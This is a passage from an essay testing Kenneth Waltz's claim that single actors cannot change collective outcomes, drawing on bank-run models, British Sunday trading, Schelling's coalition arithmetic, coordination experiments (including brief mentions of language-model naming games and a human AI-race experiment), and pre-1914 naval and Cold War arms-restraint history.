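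In the example, waiting is the better choice as long as no more than about 56 of the 100 people withdraw. If 56 withdraw, the 44 who wait each get slightly more than $1.28. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how large such a group has to be.

Minor events can change depositors' expectations. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and even sunspots. Diamond notes that a false newspaper story may start a run even among readers who know it is false, because they expect other people to act on it. He adds that a bank is wise to have a large lobby, so that a queue does not reach the street and alarm passers-by. For a run to end, each depositor has to be confident that it will stop and that the others are confident too. By the same reasoning, one person can sometimes end a run if all the depositors see what she does and know that the others have seen it, which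 matters more than the size of her deposit.

Waltz can reply that confidence of this kind is fragile, and that bankers and governments came to rely on changes in the rules instead. One such change is to suspend withdrawals, which in the example means the bank announces that it will pay the first 25 people and then close the counter until the second period. A patient depositor can then count on $1.81 whatever the others do, so she has no reason to run. But if the number of people with urgent needs varies unpredictably, some of them will find the counter closed. American banks often suspended payment this way before the 1930s, and it was unpopular.

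Deposit insurance removes this difficulty because the government promises that depositors will receive what the bank owes them, however many withdraw. The government can keep this promise because it can tax people, including those who have already withdrawn their money. A bank has to pay customers in the order they arrive and cannot take the money back, while a private insurer would need reserves large enough for a general run. In the simplest version of the model, the government never has to collect the tax, because depositors who believe the promise do not run.

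Diamond and Dybvig credited institutions dating from the Great Depression with preventing bank runs in the United States since the 1930s. In a 2017 interview on the Olin Blog, Dybvig recalled that a listener at an early presentation asked why anyone should care about runs when they no longer happened. Deposit insurance did not cover deposits above a limit, however, and the 1983 article lists two runs from the previous year that started and then stopped. Insurance also gives banks a reason to take more risk, so the two economists expected that it would need to be combined with regulation.

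They also compared insurance with a central bank that may lend to a troubled bank but does not have to. Doubt about whether it will lend can itself start a run, and they thought something like this had happened in the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent too little. This supports Waltz's argument, because it suggests that reassurance works poorly without a binding commitment.

The reply justifies a weaker claim about remedies than Waltz's. A change in expectations can end a bank run, and a change in the rules can prevent the next one. Even this weaker claim is discouraging for states, because deposit insurance depends on an authority that can tax everybody, and no such authority exists under anarchy. A bank can suspend withdrawals without a government because depositors can only withdraw their money through the bank, but no state has that kind of control over its rivals' weapons.

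### Shops that open on Sunday

Sunday trading resembles a prisoner's dilemma more closely. If customers spend the same amount each week however many days the shops are open, then shops that all open on Sundays share the same takings as before and pay an extra day's wages. But a shop takes trade from its rivals if it alone opens, and loses trade to them if it alone stays closed. As long as that trade is worth more than the wages, each shop does better to open whatever its rivals do. A shopkeeper who is certain that the others will close has the most to gain by opening, so confidence in the others does not keep the shops closed.

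Something similar happened in Britain in the early 1990s. The law prohibited most large shops from opening on Sundays, but supermarkets and do-it-yourself stores had done so for at least three years wherever local authorities let them. *Sunday trading, brought within the law at last, is old hat* (Connon, 1994) reported that two of the fiercest opponents of Sunday opening were Marks & Spencer and the John Lewis Partnership, which owned John Lewis department stores and Waitrose supermarkets. Waitrose complained that it was losing business to competitors who broke the law.

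Marks & Spencer and John Lewis tried to get a rule that would bind everyone. *M & S to open on Sundays* (Brown, 1994) reports that Marks & Spencer gave money and staff to a campaign to limit Sunday opening to the four Sundays before Christmas, and that John Lewis supported a group called Keep Sunday Special. After the House of Commons voted to let large shops open for six hours, Marks & Spencer dropped its campaign and prepared to open some of its stores, saying, "We are realists." When the new law took effect in August, Waitrose opened about 18 of its 108 shops. Industry observers thought these were the shops that competition had hurt most. Marks & Spencer chose tourist areas, shopping centres and other places where it expected to lose trade by staying closed.

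This is much as Waltz would have predicted, since shops that disliked Sunday trading took it up where staying closed while rivals opened was expensive. But the pressure was uneven. The John Lewis department stores stayed closed out of commitment to their full-time staff, who made up more than three-quarters of the workforce, and Harrods and Selfridges in London stayed closed too. The Independent observed that Waitrose was one of the weaker supermarket chains and could not afford to stay closed. The claim that actors are penalised for holding out therefore depends on their position, because a shop with loyal customers and few close rivals can follow its preferences without losing much money. The claim that one actor's choice does not change the result held up better, since Sunday trading spread even though John Lewis stayed closed.

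The British case also qualifies Waltz's remedy. Britain had a rule for all shops before 1994, but it failed because enforcement was patchy. It may even have left the shops that obeyed it worse off, since they lost trade to those that did not. The law that replaced it is looser but still sets a common rule for large shops. Bolton Council's *Sunday trading* explains that shops of more than 280 square metres may open for any six continuous hours between 10am and 6pm, while smaller shops may open when they like. Some do-it-yourself stores had to shorten their Sunday hours when the new law came into force.

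Opening hours also involve a coordination problem, so they are not a pure prisoner's dilemma either. *Why Shops Close Again* (Kosfeld, 1999) models a town that has just lifted its limits on opening hours. Staying open late is profitable only if customers come, and customers come only if they expect to find shops open. Shops may therefore go back to closing in the evening without any rule requiring it, even when both they and their customers would gain from late opening.

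### Why knowledge and goodwill do not supply the means

Waltz accepted that the people in his examples understand their situation. The traveller knows that empty trains will stop running, but she drives anyway because her ticket alone would not keep them running. She has no way to make her choice depend on everyone else's.

Waltz thought that those who urge states to put the common interest first had overlooked the limits on what a state can achieve alone. In the 1950s, fear of nuclear war led some people to conclude that the world must disarm or perish. In the 1970s, population growth, poverty and pollution led others to conclude that governments must serve the needs of the whole planet before their own. Waltz did not dispute that the dangers were real. He replied that "necessities do not create possibilities", and that knowing what the world needs does not give any state the means to bring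 it about. A government that accepts the advice still can't make its rivals accept it. If it makes sacrifices alone, it may weaken itself and leave the danger unchanged. Waltz mentioned Winston Churchill, who saw that the naval race with Germany would lead to disaster yet thought Britain had no realistic choice but to compete.

In Waltz's view, better theory would not solve the problem. Macroeconomics is useful because a national government can act on it, for example by changing taxes or the money supply. Someone might build a similar theory of world politics, with totals for arms spending, trade and deaths in war, but there would be no world government to use it. States would still have to act on it one by one, each looking after its own safety.

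Waltz's argument is convincing where the situation is a prisoner's dilemma and the actors care mainly about their own results. In an assurance game, knowledge does help if the actors know what the others know and intend. Goodwill can also change which game they are in. If every shopkeeper valued a free Sunday more than the trade he could take from a closed rival, each would prefer to close as long as the others did, and would need only assurance that they would. Waltz would answer that a state can seldom be sure its rivals have such preferences, and that a mistake about this could harm it far more than losing a day's takings would harm a shopkeeper.

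Waltz's comparison of states with consumers also obscures a difference in numbers. One traveller among thousands is too small to affect a railway, but a great power is not small, and Waltz himself said that only agents of great capability can accomplish great tasks. If one of two rivals stops arming, the race between them ends, so the outcome has literally changed. But the other state may keep its lead and use it. Among great powers, the case against acting alone must therefore rest mostly on the penalty claim and on how likely the rival is to take advantage.

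## How many actors must change before the result does?

Some cases fall between that of the lone railway traveller and that of one of two great powers. In these cases, several actors, though perhaps not all, must change together before the result does. The number needed depends on how their efforts combine and on what the actors who stay out gain from those who join.

### The smallest group that gains

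Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) takes its first example from ice hockey. Players knew that a blow to the head could be terrible, yet many went without helmets, some out of vanity and some because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that this was foolish but said he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

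Schelling used either-or choices like this one to extend the prisoner's dilemma from two players to many. In his definition, a many-person prisoner's dilemma meets four conditions, where "cooperate" means choosing the option that is worse for oneself and better for everyone else:

1. All the players have the same two options and the same payoffs.
2. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.
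3. Each player is better off the more of the others cooperate, whichever option he has chosen himself.
4. There is a number k, greater than 1, such that k or more players who cooperate do better than if nobody had, even if all the rest hold out. A group smaller than k does not.

The number k is the size of the minimum viable coalition. Suppose there are ten actors, and that cooperating lowers an actor's own payoff by 2.5 and raises each of the other nine actors' payoffs by 1. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0. If m actors cooperate, each of them gets (m − 1) − 2.5, while each outsider gets m.

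| Number cooperating | Each cooperator gets | Each outsider gets | A cooperator who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

A single cooperator loses 2.5, as Waltz's penalty claim predicts. Three cooperators lose 0.5 each and four gain 0.5 each, so k is 4. But any of the four would get 3 by leaving, because it would avoid the cost of 2.5 and still benefit from the other three. Leaving is always worth 2.5, however many cooperate. So k is the smallest number of members an agreement can have and still leave them better off than no agreement. Something still has to hold the members to it, and Schelling mentions enforceable contracts, coercion and a golden rule.

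The six outsiders can also form a second group. Each gets 4 while only the first group cooperates. If three of them also cooperated, those three would get only 3.5 each, but if four did, those four would get 4.5 each. The last two would then get 8 each by staying out, compared with 6.5 each if both joined, so they would stay out. Had the first group contained seven actors, the remaining three would have been too few to gain from forming a second group. Schelling concluded that a coalition can be too large, since it may leave outsiders with no reason to organise.

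### Why the number outside can matter more

In this example, four cooperators gain the same amount whether there are six outsiders or six hundred, because outsiders take the benefits without doing any damage. Schelling gives the example of a lighthouse. If enough whalers share the cost that the light is worth more to each of them than he pays, they gain from building it, however many other ships use it for free.

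Whether an agreement to catch fewer whales succeeds depends on how many vessels stay outside it. If enough outsiders hunt without limit, they will take whatever the restrained crews leave, and those crews will be no better off, however many there are. A coalition of twenty vessels might succeed if there are five outsiders and fail if there are fifty.

Schelling also gave a numerical example, in which a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at a time. If there are 100 shipowners, 90 of them can prevent this by each operating a third of the time, which puts 30 of their vessels in the harbour on any day alongside the 10 belonging to owners who don't take part. If there are 120 owners, all of them would have to take part.

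The temptation to stay out also differs between these cases. The more crews restrain themselves, the more whales are left for a crew that does not, so an agreement on whaling becomes harder to maintain as it grows. A lighthouse, by contrast, costs each contributor less as more join. Agreements to limit arms resemble the whaling case whenever an outsider can take advantage of others' restraint. If three of four naval rivals stop building ships, the fourth has more to gain from building. Three states that share the cost of charting a dangerous strait, however, lose nothing if a fourth uses the charts.

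### When a group can carry the rest with it

In the first example, the outsiders never want to join, however many of the ten actors cooperate. A small change in the payoffs makes them want to join once enough others cooperate. Suppose each cooperator still gives 1 to every fellow cooperator but only 0.4 to each outsider, as members of a trading club might favour one another. A group still needs at least four members to gain. But once five are cooperating, an outsider gets 2 by staying out and 2.5 by joining, so it joins, and the rest follow for the same reason. When all ten cooperate, each gets 6.5 and would get only 3.6 by leaving.

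This is an assurance game with ten players and two critical numbers. Four actors can make themselves better off by joining together, and five can lead everyone else to join. Schelling described reaching the larger number as getting over a hump. The first five must all stay until a sixth joins, even though each gets 1.5 by staying and would get 1.6 by leaving. After that, nobody has a reason to leave.

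Schelling also showed that some prisoner's dilemmas are assurance games with too few players. If the trading club were limited to five members, each would do slightly better by holding out even when the other four cooperated, and the cooperative equilibrium would disappear. Having fewer actors can make agreement easier to negotiate, but it can also leave too few to reach the number at which cooperating is better than holding out.

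So far all the actors have been alike. The sociologist Mark Granovetter dropped this assumption in 1978 and gave each person a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person will. The economist Timur Kuran later used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. *Schelling Games, Kuran Dominos and Electoral Coalitions* (Kaminski 2015) illustrates it with a society of ten. A dissident will protest alone, so his threshold is 0. The dictator will never join the revolution, so his threshold is 10. Two people have a threshold of 2, and the other six have thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

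The dissident protests alone because nobody else will join a single protester. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and needs only one companion, she joins him. Two protesters are enough for the next person, three for the one after, and so on until everyone except the dictator has joined. The average threshold falls only from 4.7 to 4.6, but the number of protesters rises from one to nine.

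This contradicts the claim that one actor's change leaves the result as it was. It happens only because the other people were already willing to act if enough others did, and because their thresholds formed a series without gaps. In the trading club everyone has a threshold of five, so no single actor can start a change, but five acting together can bring in all the rest. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody is persuaded to cooperate, however many others do. An observer who knows only that nobody is cooperating cannot tell these three situations apart. People living under a dictator also have good reason to hide their thresholds.

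A change by one actor can also lead others to do the opposite. When few people are vaccinated against a disease, getting vaccinated is the better choice. As more people get vaccinated, the risk to the rest falls, and refusing becomes more attractive. Kaminski shows that the vaccination rate then tends to settle where the two options are equally good. If a doctor persuades one more family to accept the vaccine, the risk to others falls a little, and another family may decide not to bother, so the rate stays roughly the same. Similarly, when one ally raises its military spending, its partners may lower theirs, leaving the total roughly unchanged.

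### The sum, the weakest effort and the best effort

In the ten-actor example, contributions add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that a shared result can also depend on the smallest contribution or on the largest. He imagined a low-lying island where each inhabitant maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the least careful inhabitant determines how safe everyone is. His example for the largest contribution was a ring of batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming missile. A single hit saves the city, so its safety depends on the most accurate battery.

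Suppose three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and one of them then does 2 more.

| Which state does more | Sum of efforts | Weakest effort | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| The state at 2 | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| The state at 5 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| The state at 9 | 18 | 2 | 11 |

If the result depends on the sum of all actors' efforts, a careful actor improves it in proportion to its own effort, provided the others do not cut back. If the result depends on the weakest effort, an actor that is already more careful than the worst one does not improve it by taking more care, and would do better to help the worst one improve. If the result depends on the best effort, one capable actor is enough without the others' cooperation.

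The same technology can belong to different classes depending on the goal. Discovering a vaccine is a best-effort problem, because one successful laboratory can supply the world. Keeping a dangerous virus from escaping is a weakest-effort problem, because the least careful laboratory that holds it can cause the outbreak. A state that closes its own laboratory removes one source of danger, but an outbreak can still start at another.

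Actors also differ in size. Waltz built his theory around the great powers because he thought they set the conditions for other states, much as the largest firms do in a market. Schelling's model assumes equal players, but he suggested counting an actor twice the size of the others as a coalition of two. If four of the ten actors in the first example merged, the new actor would give up 10 to cooperate, and its four parts would gain 12 in total from one another's cooperation. It would come out 2 ahead even if the other six did nothing. It would have no reason to stop, even though each of the six would gain 4 without cooperating. A merger of three would give up 7.5 and gain only 6, so it would not cooperate alone.

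A large actor can do alone what a group of small ones could do only under an agreement, but only if it receives enough of the benefit. A great power that pays to keep a sea route open benefits because it uses the route heavily, but if it disarms alone, much of the benefit goes to its rival.

### When the weakest effort decides

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment on the weakest-effort case with undergraduates. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design and results. Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds without talking to one another. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and then normally learned only the lowest effort in the group. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for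 every unit of the lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own.

If all the students chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by making less effort than the rest, so this was an assurance game, and everyone preferred the same outcome. Even so, 72 per cent of the students reached the lowest effort within ten rounds.

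Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free for the same groups, and 84 per cent of students immediately chose the highest effort, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds, although these students had just seen one another choose the highest. Students also played the original game in pairs. When the pairs stayed the same, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but when partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

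Group size matters so much because a student gains from choosing 7 only if everybody else does too. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose one of those numbers. Choosing 1 earns $0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 otherwise, so it is worth the risk only if the chance that they all do is at least a half. If each of the others is 95 per cent likely to choose 7, a student with one partner should choose 7. A student with fifteen companions has only a 46 per cent chance that all of them will, and should choose 1. A large group can therefore end up with the lowest result even if none of its members is greedy or foolish.

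These results support Waltz in a case where theory seemed to leave more room for confidence. Nearly everyone raised their effort when the cost was removed and lowered it when the cost returned, and the memory of recent success did little to prevent the decline. But most of the fixed pairs learned to trust each other under the same payoffs, which is evidence against him. The great powers are more like the fixed pairs than the large groups, because they are few and deal with the same rivals for decades.

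Some people also do more than their expectations justify. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players in a repeated game of this type what minimum effort they expected from the others. Many consistently chose more effort than that minimum. The extra effort lowers such a player's own payoff, and the result does not improve unless the weakest member responds.

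In a related experiment, the three economists made earnings depend on the median effort, instead of the lowest, in a group of nine. Crawford reports that these groups settled at whatever the median was in the first round. One player can seldom move the median by much, but several who start high can determine the result for the whole group.

### One person who always contributes

In an assurance game, cooperation depends on whether people trust one another. When people can contribute to a common fund, as in a many-person prisoner's dilemma, they also have a reason to cheat. In *Suckers or Saviors*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) studied what happens in this kind of dilemma when one group member contributes in every round, whatever the others do.

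In their main experiment, groups of four played 20 rounds and knew when the game would end. Each player began a round with 60 units and could keep them or put them into a group account. Units bought chances in a lottery. Every contribution paid 40 units to each of the four members. A lone contributor ended the round with 40 units instead of 60, while two contributors got 80 each, so k was 2. In some groups, one of the four was secretly working for the experimenters and contributed every round.

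During the last five rounds, when cooperation usually collapses, the other members of these groups contributed 65 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for players in the comparison groups. The experiment had only 48 students, and Weber and Murnighan left out one comparison group in which a real participant had contributed in each of the first 18 rounds. The others in that group had also contributed a great deal, so leaving it out widened the gap.

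The constant contributors did no worse than members of groups without one, which Weber and Murnighan took as evidence that constant contributors were not suckers. But a constant contributor can never earn more than any other member of her own group, because each member who keeps the 60 units gains 20 by doing so. Which comparison matters depends on what an actor cares about. A student who wants lottery tickets should compare herself with students in other groups, but a state that fears its neighbours has to compare itself with them, and if it always contributes, it falls behind any neighbour that does not.

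The effect was weaker where k was larger. Weber and Murnighan reanalysed an older experiment in which each unit contributed returned either 0.75 or 0.30 of a unit to every member of a group of four. Two full contributors were enough for both to gain when the return was 0.75, but all four had to contribute nearly everything when it was 0.30. In groups with a constant contributor, the other members contributed more often at both returns, but they gave larger amounts only at 0.75. The experimenters had not planted the constant contributors, so some may have kept contributing because the other members were generous.

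In a further experiment, the person who always contributed was described to the group as either a doctoral student or a part-time secretary. Contributions were higher with either one than in groups without a constant contributor, and the doctoral student had the larger effect. None of the players ranked the secretary as the most influential member. People may therefore respond to an example without noticing, so this kind of influence may be hard to detect by asking them.

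Older experiments with only two players had different results. Weber and Murnighan cite a 1965 experiment in which unconditional cooperation brought some cooperation in return at first, but players who realised that their partner would never retaliate tended to stop cooperating altogether. One person's steady example can change what the rest of a larger group regard as normal behaviour, but in a pair the only other person is the one who can exploit it. Unconditional cooperation therefore looks less promising in a rivalry between two great powers.

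Payoffs also matter when only two players interact. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* describes online experiments using eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which one player moved first and the other could respond. Few second movers returned cooperation in all eight. Second movers returned it more often when they had less to gain by exploiting the first mover and when doing so would have hurt the first mover more. The finding about gains agrees with what Jervis had argued about states. The finding about harm suggests that some people cooperate out of concern for the other player, which a government may not feel towards a rival.

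### A committed quarter

A minority can sometimes win over a majority without offering it any reward. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Nobody knew how large the group was, but every group soon settled on a single name.

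The experimenters then added committed people, who always used a different name. In the five groups where they made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the ordinary members switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single additional committed person determined whether the new name took over.

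Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the name that most of their recent partners used. On average, participants behaved as if they remembered about twelve partners. If 15 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of the last twelve did so is about 1 in 1,500. If 25 per cent use it, the chance is about 1 in 70. A few people therefore switch, and each switch makes others more likely to switch too.

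Centola and colleagues acknowledge that the 25 per cent figure does not apply everywhere. In their model, persuading people with longer memories takes a larger minority, though still less than half the population. The more serious limit on applying the result to arms races is that everyone in this game wanted to match. Once most partners used the new name, nobody had a reason to keep the old one. In a prisoner's dilemma, if a quarter of the players cooperate unconditionally, defecting becomes more rewarding for the others. The committed minority also consisted of the experimenters' assistants, who did not bear the losses from failed matches.

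The result is more relevant to rules that states follow because other states do, such as diplomatic forms, technical standards and navigation conventions. A committed group may change such rules while it is still well short of a majority.

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues tried a similar naming game with populations of language models. Randomly chosen pairs of models picked words from a short list, with a reward for a match and a penalty for a mismatch. Whole populations came to agree on one word, although each model could see only the choices made in its own pairings. Sometimes they agreed on a word that a model by itself was unlikely to choose, which is a clear, small example of Waltz's point that one can't infer the outcome from the dispositions of the parts. Minorities of models committed to a different word could also overturn an established one.

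It is uncertain how far such results apply to people. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that giving models a fixed set of neighbours did not keep them cooperating, and notes that experiments with people are still necessary. Language models learn from what people write about games and cooperation, so their choices may repeat familiar descriptions of human behaviour without having the same causes as that behaviour.

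### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a game, based on mathematical models of AI races, that comes closer to an arms race. The 340 people who completed it played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

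Choosing Unsafe also carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything he had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which he had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

Players had a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, he wins the race by half a step. Even in the treatment with the highest risk, his expected payoff rises to about 99 points, while the other player's falls to under 9. If both always choose Unsafe in that treatment, they can expect about 7 points each.

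Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but this did not happen. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks also did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The 10 per cent treatment, which the researchers added later, did differ from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Unsafe play was less common in this treatment according to the caption of the chart comparing the treatments, while the regressions and discussion suggest it was more common.

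The main findings come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was an Unsafe move by the rival in the previous round, which raised the odds by a factor of about 2.3. The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, it was instead those who were ahead who were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

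The stronger finding is that people were less likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had chosen Safe, which gives some hope to a player who holds back. But this is a correlation, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as the effect of one move on the next, because each move depended on everything before it. The experiment also had no comparison group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the higher immediate payoff.

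### From students to states

Laboratory games can separate causes that occur together in history, as they did in Germany after 1945. In the weakest-effort game, the same students played under different costs and in groups of different sizes, and their behaviour changed with both. This is good evidence that an arrangement can produce results its members do not want, and that a different arrangement can remove those results. Experiments can also refute general claims, such as the claim that one person who cooperates unconditionally never influences anyone, which is false at least among small groups of students playing for modest sums.

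The experiments are much weaker evidence of how large any effect would be among states. The participants are individual students who answer to nobody, whereas a head of government has to keep the support of a party, an army and perhaps an electorate. A government can also spend months on a decision that a participant makes in a minute. Some of these differences may make states more cautious than students, and others may make them less cautious.

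Participants also learn the payoffs from the instructions, so they don't face the uncertainty about a rival's aims that causes much of the security dilemma.

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter also acts as a government, setting the rules, paying the winners and preventing players from seizing one another's earnings. Players can exploit a cooperator only in ways the game allows, and they can't use an advantage from one round to exclude her from the next. A state that shows restraint and misjudges its rival may lose territory or its independence, and with them the chance to try another strategy. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether restraint spreads than of how much harm restrained actors suffer when it doesn't.

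## What happened when single states held back first?

Great powers have sometimes announced that they would give up weapons before their main rival had agreed to do the same. Britain cut its building of battleships in 1906, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1991 it withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons. If Waltz's argument about lone reformers applies to great powers, the rival should have gone on arming each time, and the state that held back should have suffered for it. Germany did go on building battleships. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme to make them. In 1991, however, it responded to the American nuclear cuts within eight days with cuts of its own.

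### British battleships and the Hague conference

The Liberal government that took office in Britain in December 1905 wanted to spend less on arms. Its Conservative predecessor had planned to begin four large armoured ships every year. Britain had just launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that navies soon measured their strength by how many such ships they had.

In July 1906 the British government reduced its naval building programme. According to Hansard (1906), the record of debates in Parliament, Britain would begin three battleships that year instead of four, two ocean-going destroyers instead of five, and eight submarines instead of twelve. The next year it would begin two battleships instead of four, and it would add a third only if its proposals to the coming peace conference at The Hague failed. The government meant the delay to convince other governments that Britain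 was serious about reducing arms.

Lord Brassey, who supported the cuts, told the House of Lords that other countries might follow Britain's example, but that Britain would have to match them if they kept building. Earl Cawdor, who had run the navy under the Conservatives, called such gestures theatrical. He recalled that in 1792 Prime Minister William Pitt had expected fifteen years of peace, shortly before a war that lasted more than twenty. He also argued that one dreadnought was worth at least two of the best older battleships, so cancelling even one was a serious loss.

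Germany did not follow the example. By May 1907, a member of Parliament was asking the prime minister whether Britain would now build the third battleship, since Germany had refused to discuss disarmament at The Hague (Hansard, 1907). Many German officials and writers thought the British proposals were a hypocritical attempt to stay ahead without paying for it. They had some reason to, because a freeze would have preserved Britain's lead. The conference set no limits on arms, and Britain built the third ship. Germany's navy law of 1908 then raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four (1914-1918-online, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, 2015).

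| Year | Large ships Britain ordered | Large ships under Germany's navy laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |

The jump to eight followed a public panic. The British Admiralty expected Germany to have thirteen dreadnoughts by February 1912 if it built at the normal rate. But the historian E. L. Woodward explains that the Admiralty feared the arms manufacturer Krupp could stockpile materials and let Germany speed up without warning. Over the four years Britain ordered sixteen ships, the same number the Conservatives had planned, so its restraint only delayed some of them.

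This looks like good evidence for the structural argument. Britain's restraint did not slow Germany down, neither side could be sure what the other was doing in its shipyards, and Britain went back to building as soon as its lead seemed in danger. Holding back did Britain little harm, however, because it was rich enough to catch up.

The timing of the German laws suggests a different explanation. The historian Ivo Lambi shows that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, had said in 1901–02 that he would bring in a new law. Under the existing one, the number of large ships begun each year would have fallen to two in 1906. Parliament passed his new law in spring 1906, before Britain announced its cuts, so only the law of 1908 could have been a response. That law also served his older aim of a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which naval strategists of the time thought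 would have an even chance of winning. The emperor and much of the educated middle class supported the programme. On this reading, Germany built ships because its leaders wanted a larger fleet, and a different government might have responded differently to Britain's cuts.

Britain's restraint may even have helped Tirpitz, since the lack of a strong British response made it easier for him to propose a further increase in 1908. But the British cuts are a weak test of what restraint can do, because the distribution of naval power had already moved in Britain's favour. Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1904–05, and Britain had settled its colonial quarrels with France. Britain also gave up ships that its government thought it could do without.

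### Churchill's naval holiday

Winston Churchill, Waltz's example of a statesman who felt bound to compete, took charge of the British navy in 1911 and soon tried to pause the naval race with Germany. In March 1912 he suggested that both countries stop building battleships for a year, and he spoke of a lasting ratio of sixteen British ships to ten German ones. He proposed a "naval holiday" again in 1913. The Spectator (1913) reported that in Manchester that October he offered to postpone four large British ships if Germany postponed the two it was due to begin the next year. His count excluded ships connected with a Canadian offer to help the British navy and any that Britain might need in the Mediterranean.

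Britain would stop only if Germany did, so this was not unilateral restraint. One would expect this position from someone who accepts Waltz's reasoning. It resembles that of the shopkeepers who wanted all shops to close on Sundays but would not close alone.

The offer failed partly because a pause would have affected Britain and Germany unequally. Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) reported that some Berlin newspapers thought Churchill wanted to let British shipyards catch up on late orders, while German yards, which were short of work, would have to close. One conservative German paper also called the proposal an interference in another country's affairs. In Britain, the opposition called the plan unworkable, and the officials who ran foreign policy did not want arms talks with Germany.

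Historians disagree about how seriously anyone took the idea of a naval holiday. 1914-1918-online treats the talk of such holidays as propaganda. The International Churchill Society (2015) quotes A. J. P. Taylor's opinion that probably only Churchill took the idea seriously, but also notes that the German ambassador in London told his government that Churchill meant it.

The naval race slowed anyway. Britain raised new taxes and kept outbuilding Germany, whose government found it much harder to raise money. More and more Germans argued that the army should come first, since France and Russia were the more immediate danger. Germany's 1908 naval law already provided for a slower building rate from 1912, and an amendment that year added only a few ships. According to the newspaper article *A Naval Agreement*, Tirpitz said early in 1913 that Germany would willingly consider a reasonable British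 proposal. He attributed this to the discovery, during a crisis in the Balkans, that the two countries' interests there did not conflict. By the outbreak of war in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

Waltz's theory explains this ending fairly well, because the richer naval power won and Germany, which had strong neighbours on land, turned back to its army. But it does not explain why Germany began a race that some observers on both sides soon saw it could not win.

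### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks, and would limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Pentagon had long argued that the country needed chemical and biological weapons to match Soviet ones, Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that week. But a six-month government review concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage.

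Nixon also supported a British draft treaty that would ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet government had wanted to deal with both together, but it accepted a separate ban in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspection system.

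American restraint seemed at first to have worked, since within three years the Soviet Union had accepted a ban on the weapons the United States had given up. But the Soviet government then created Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories that worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

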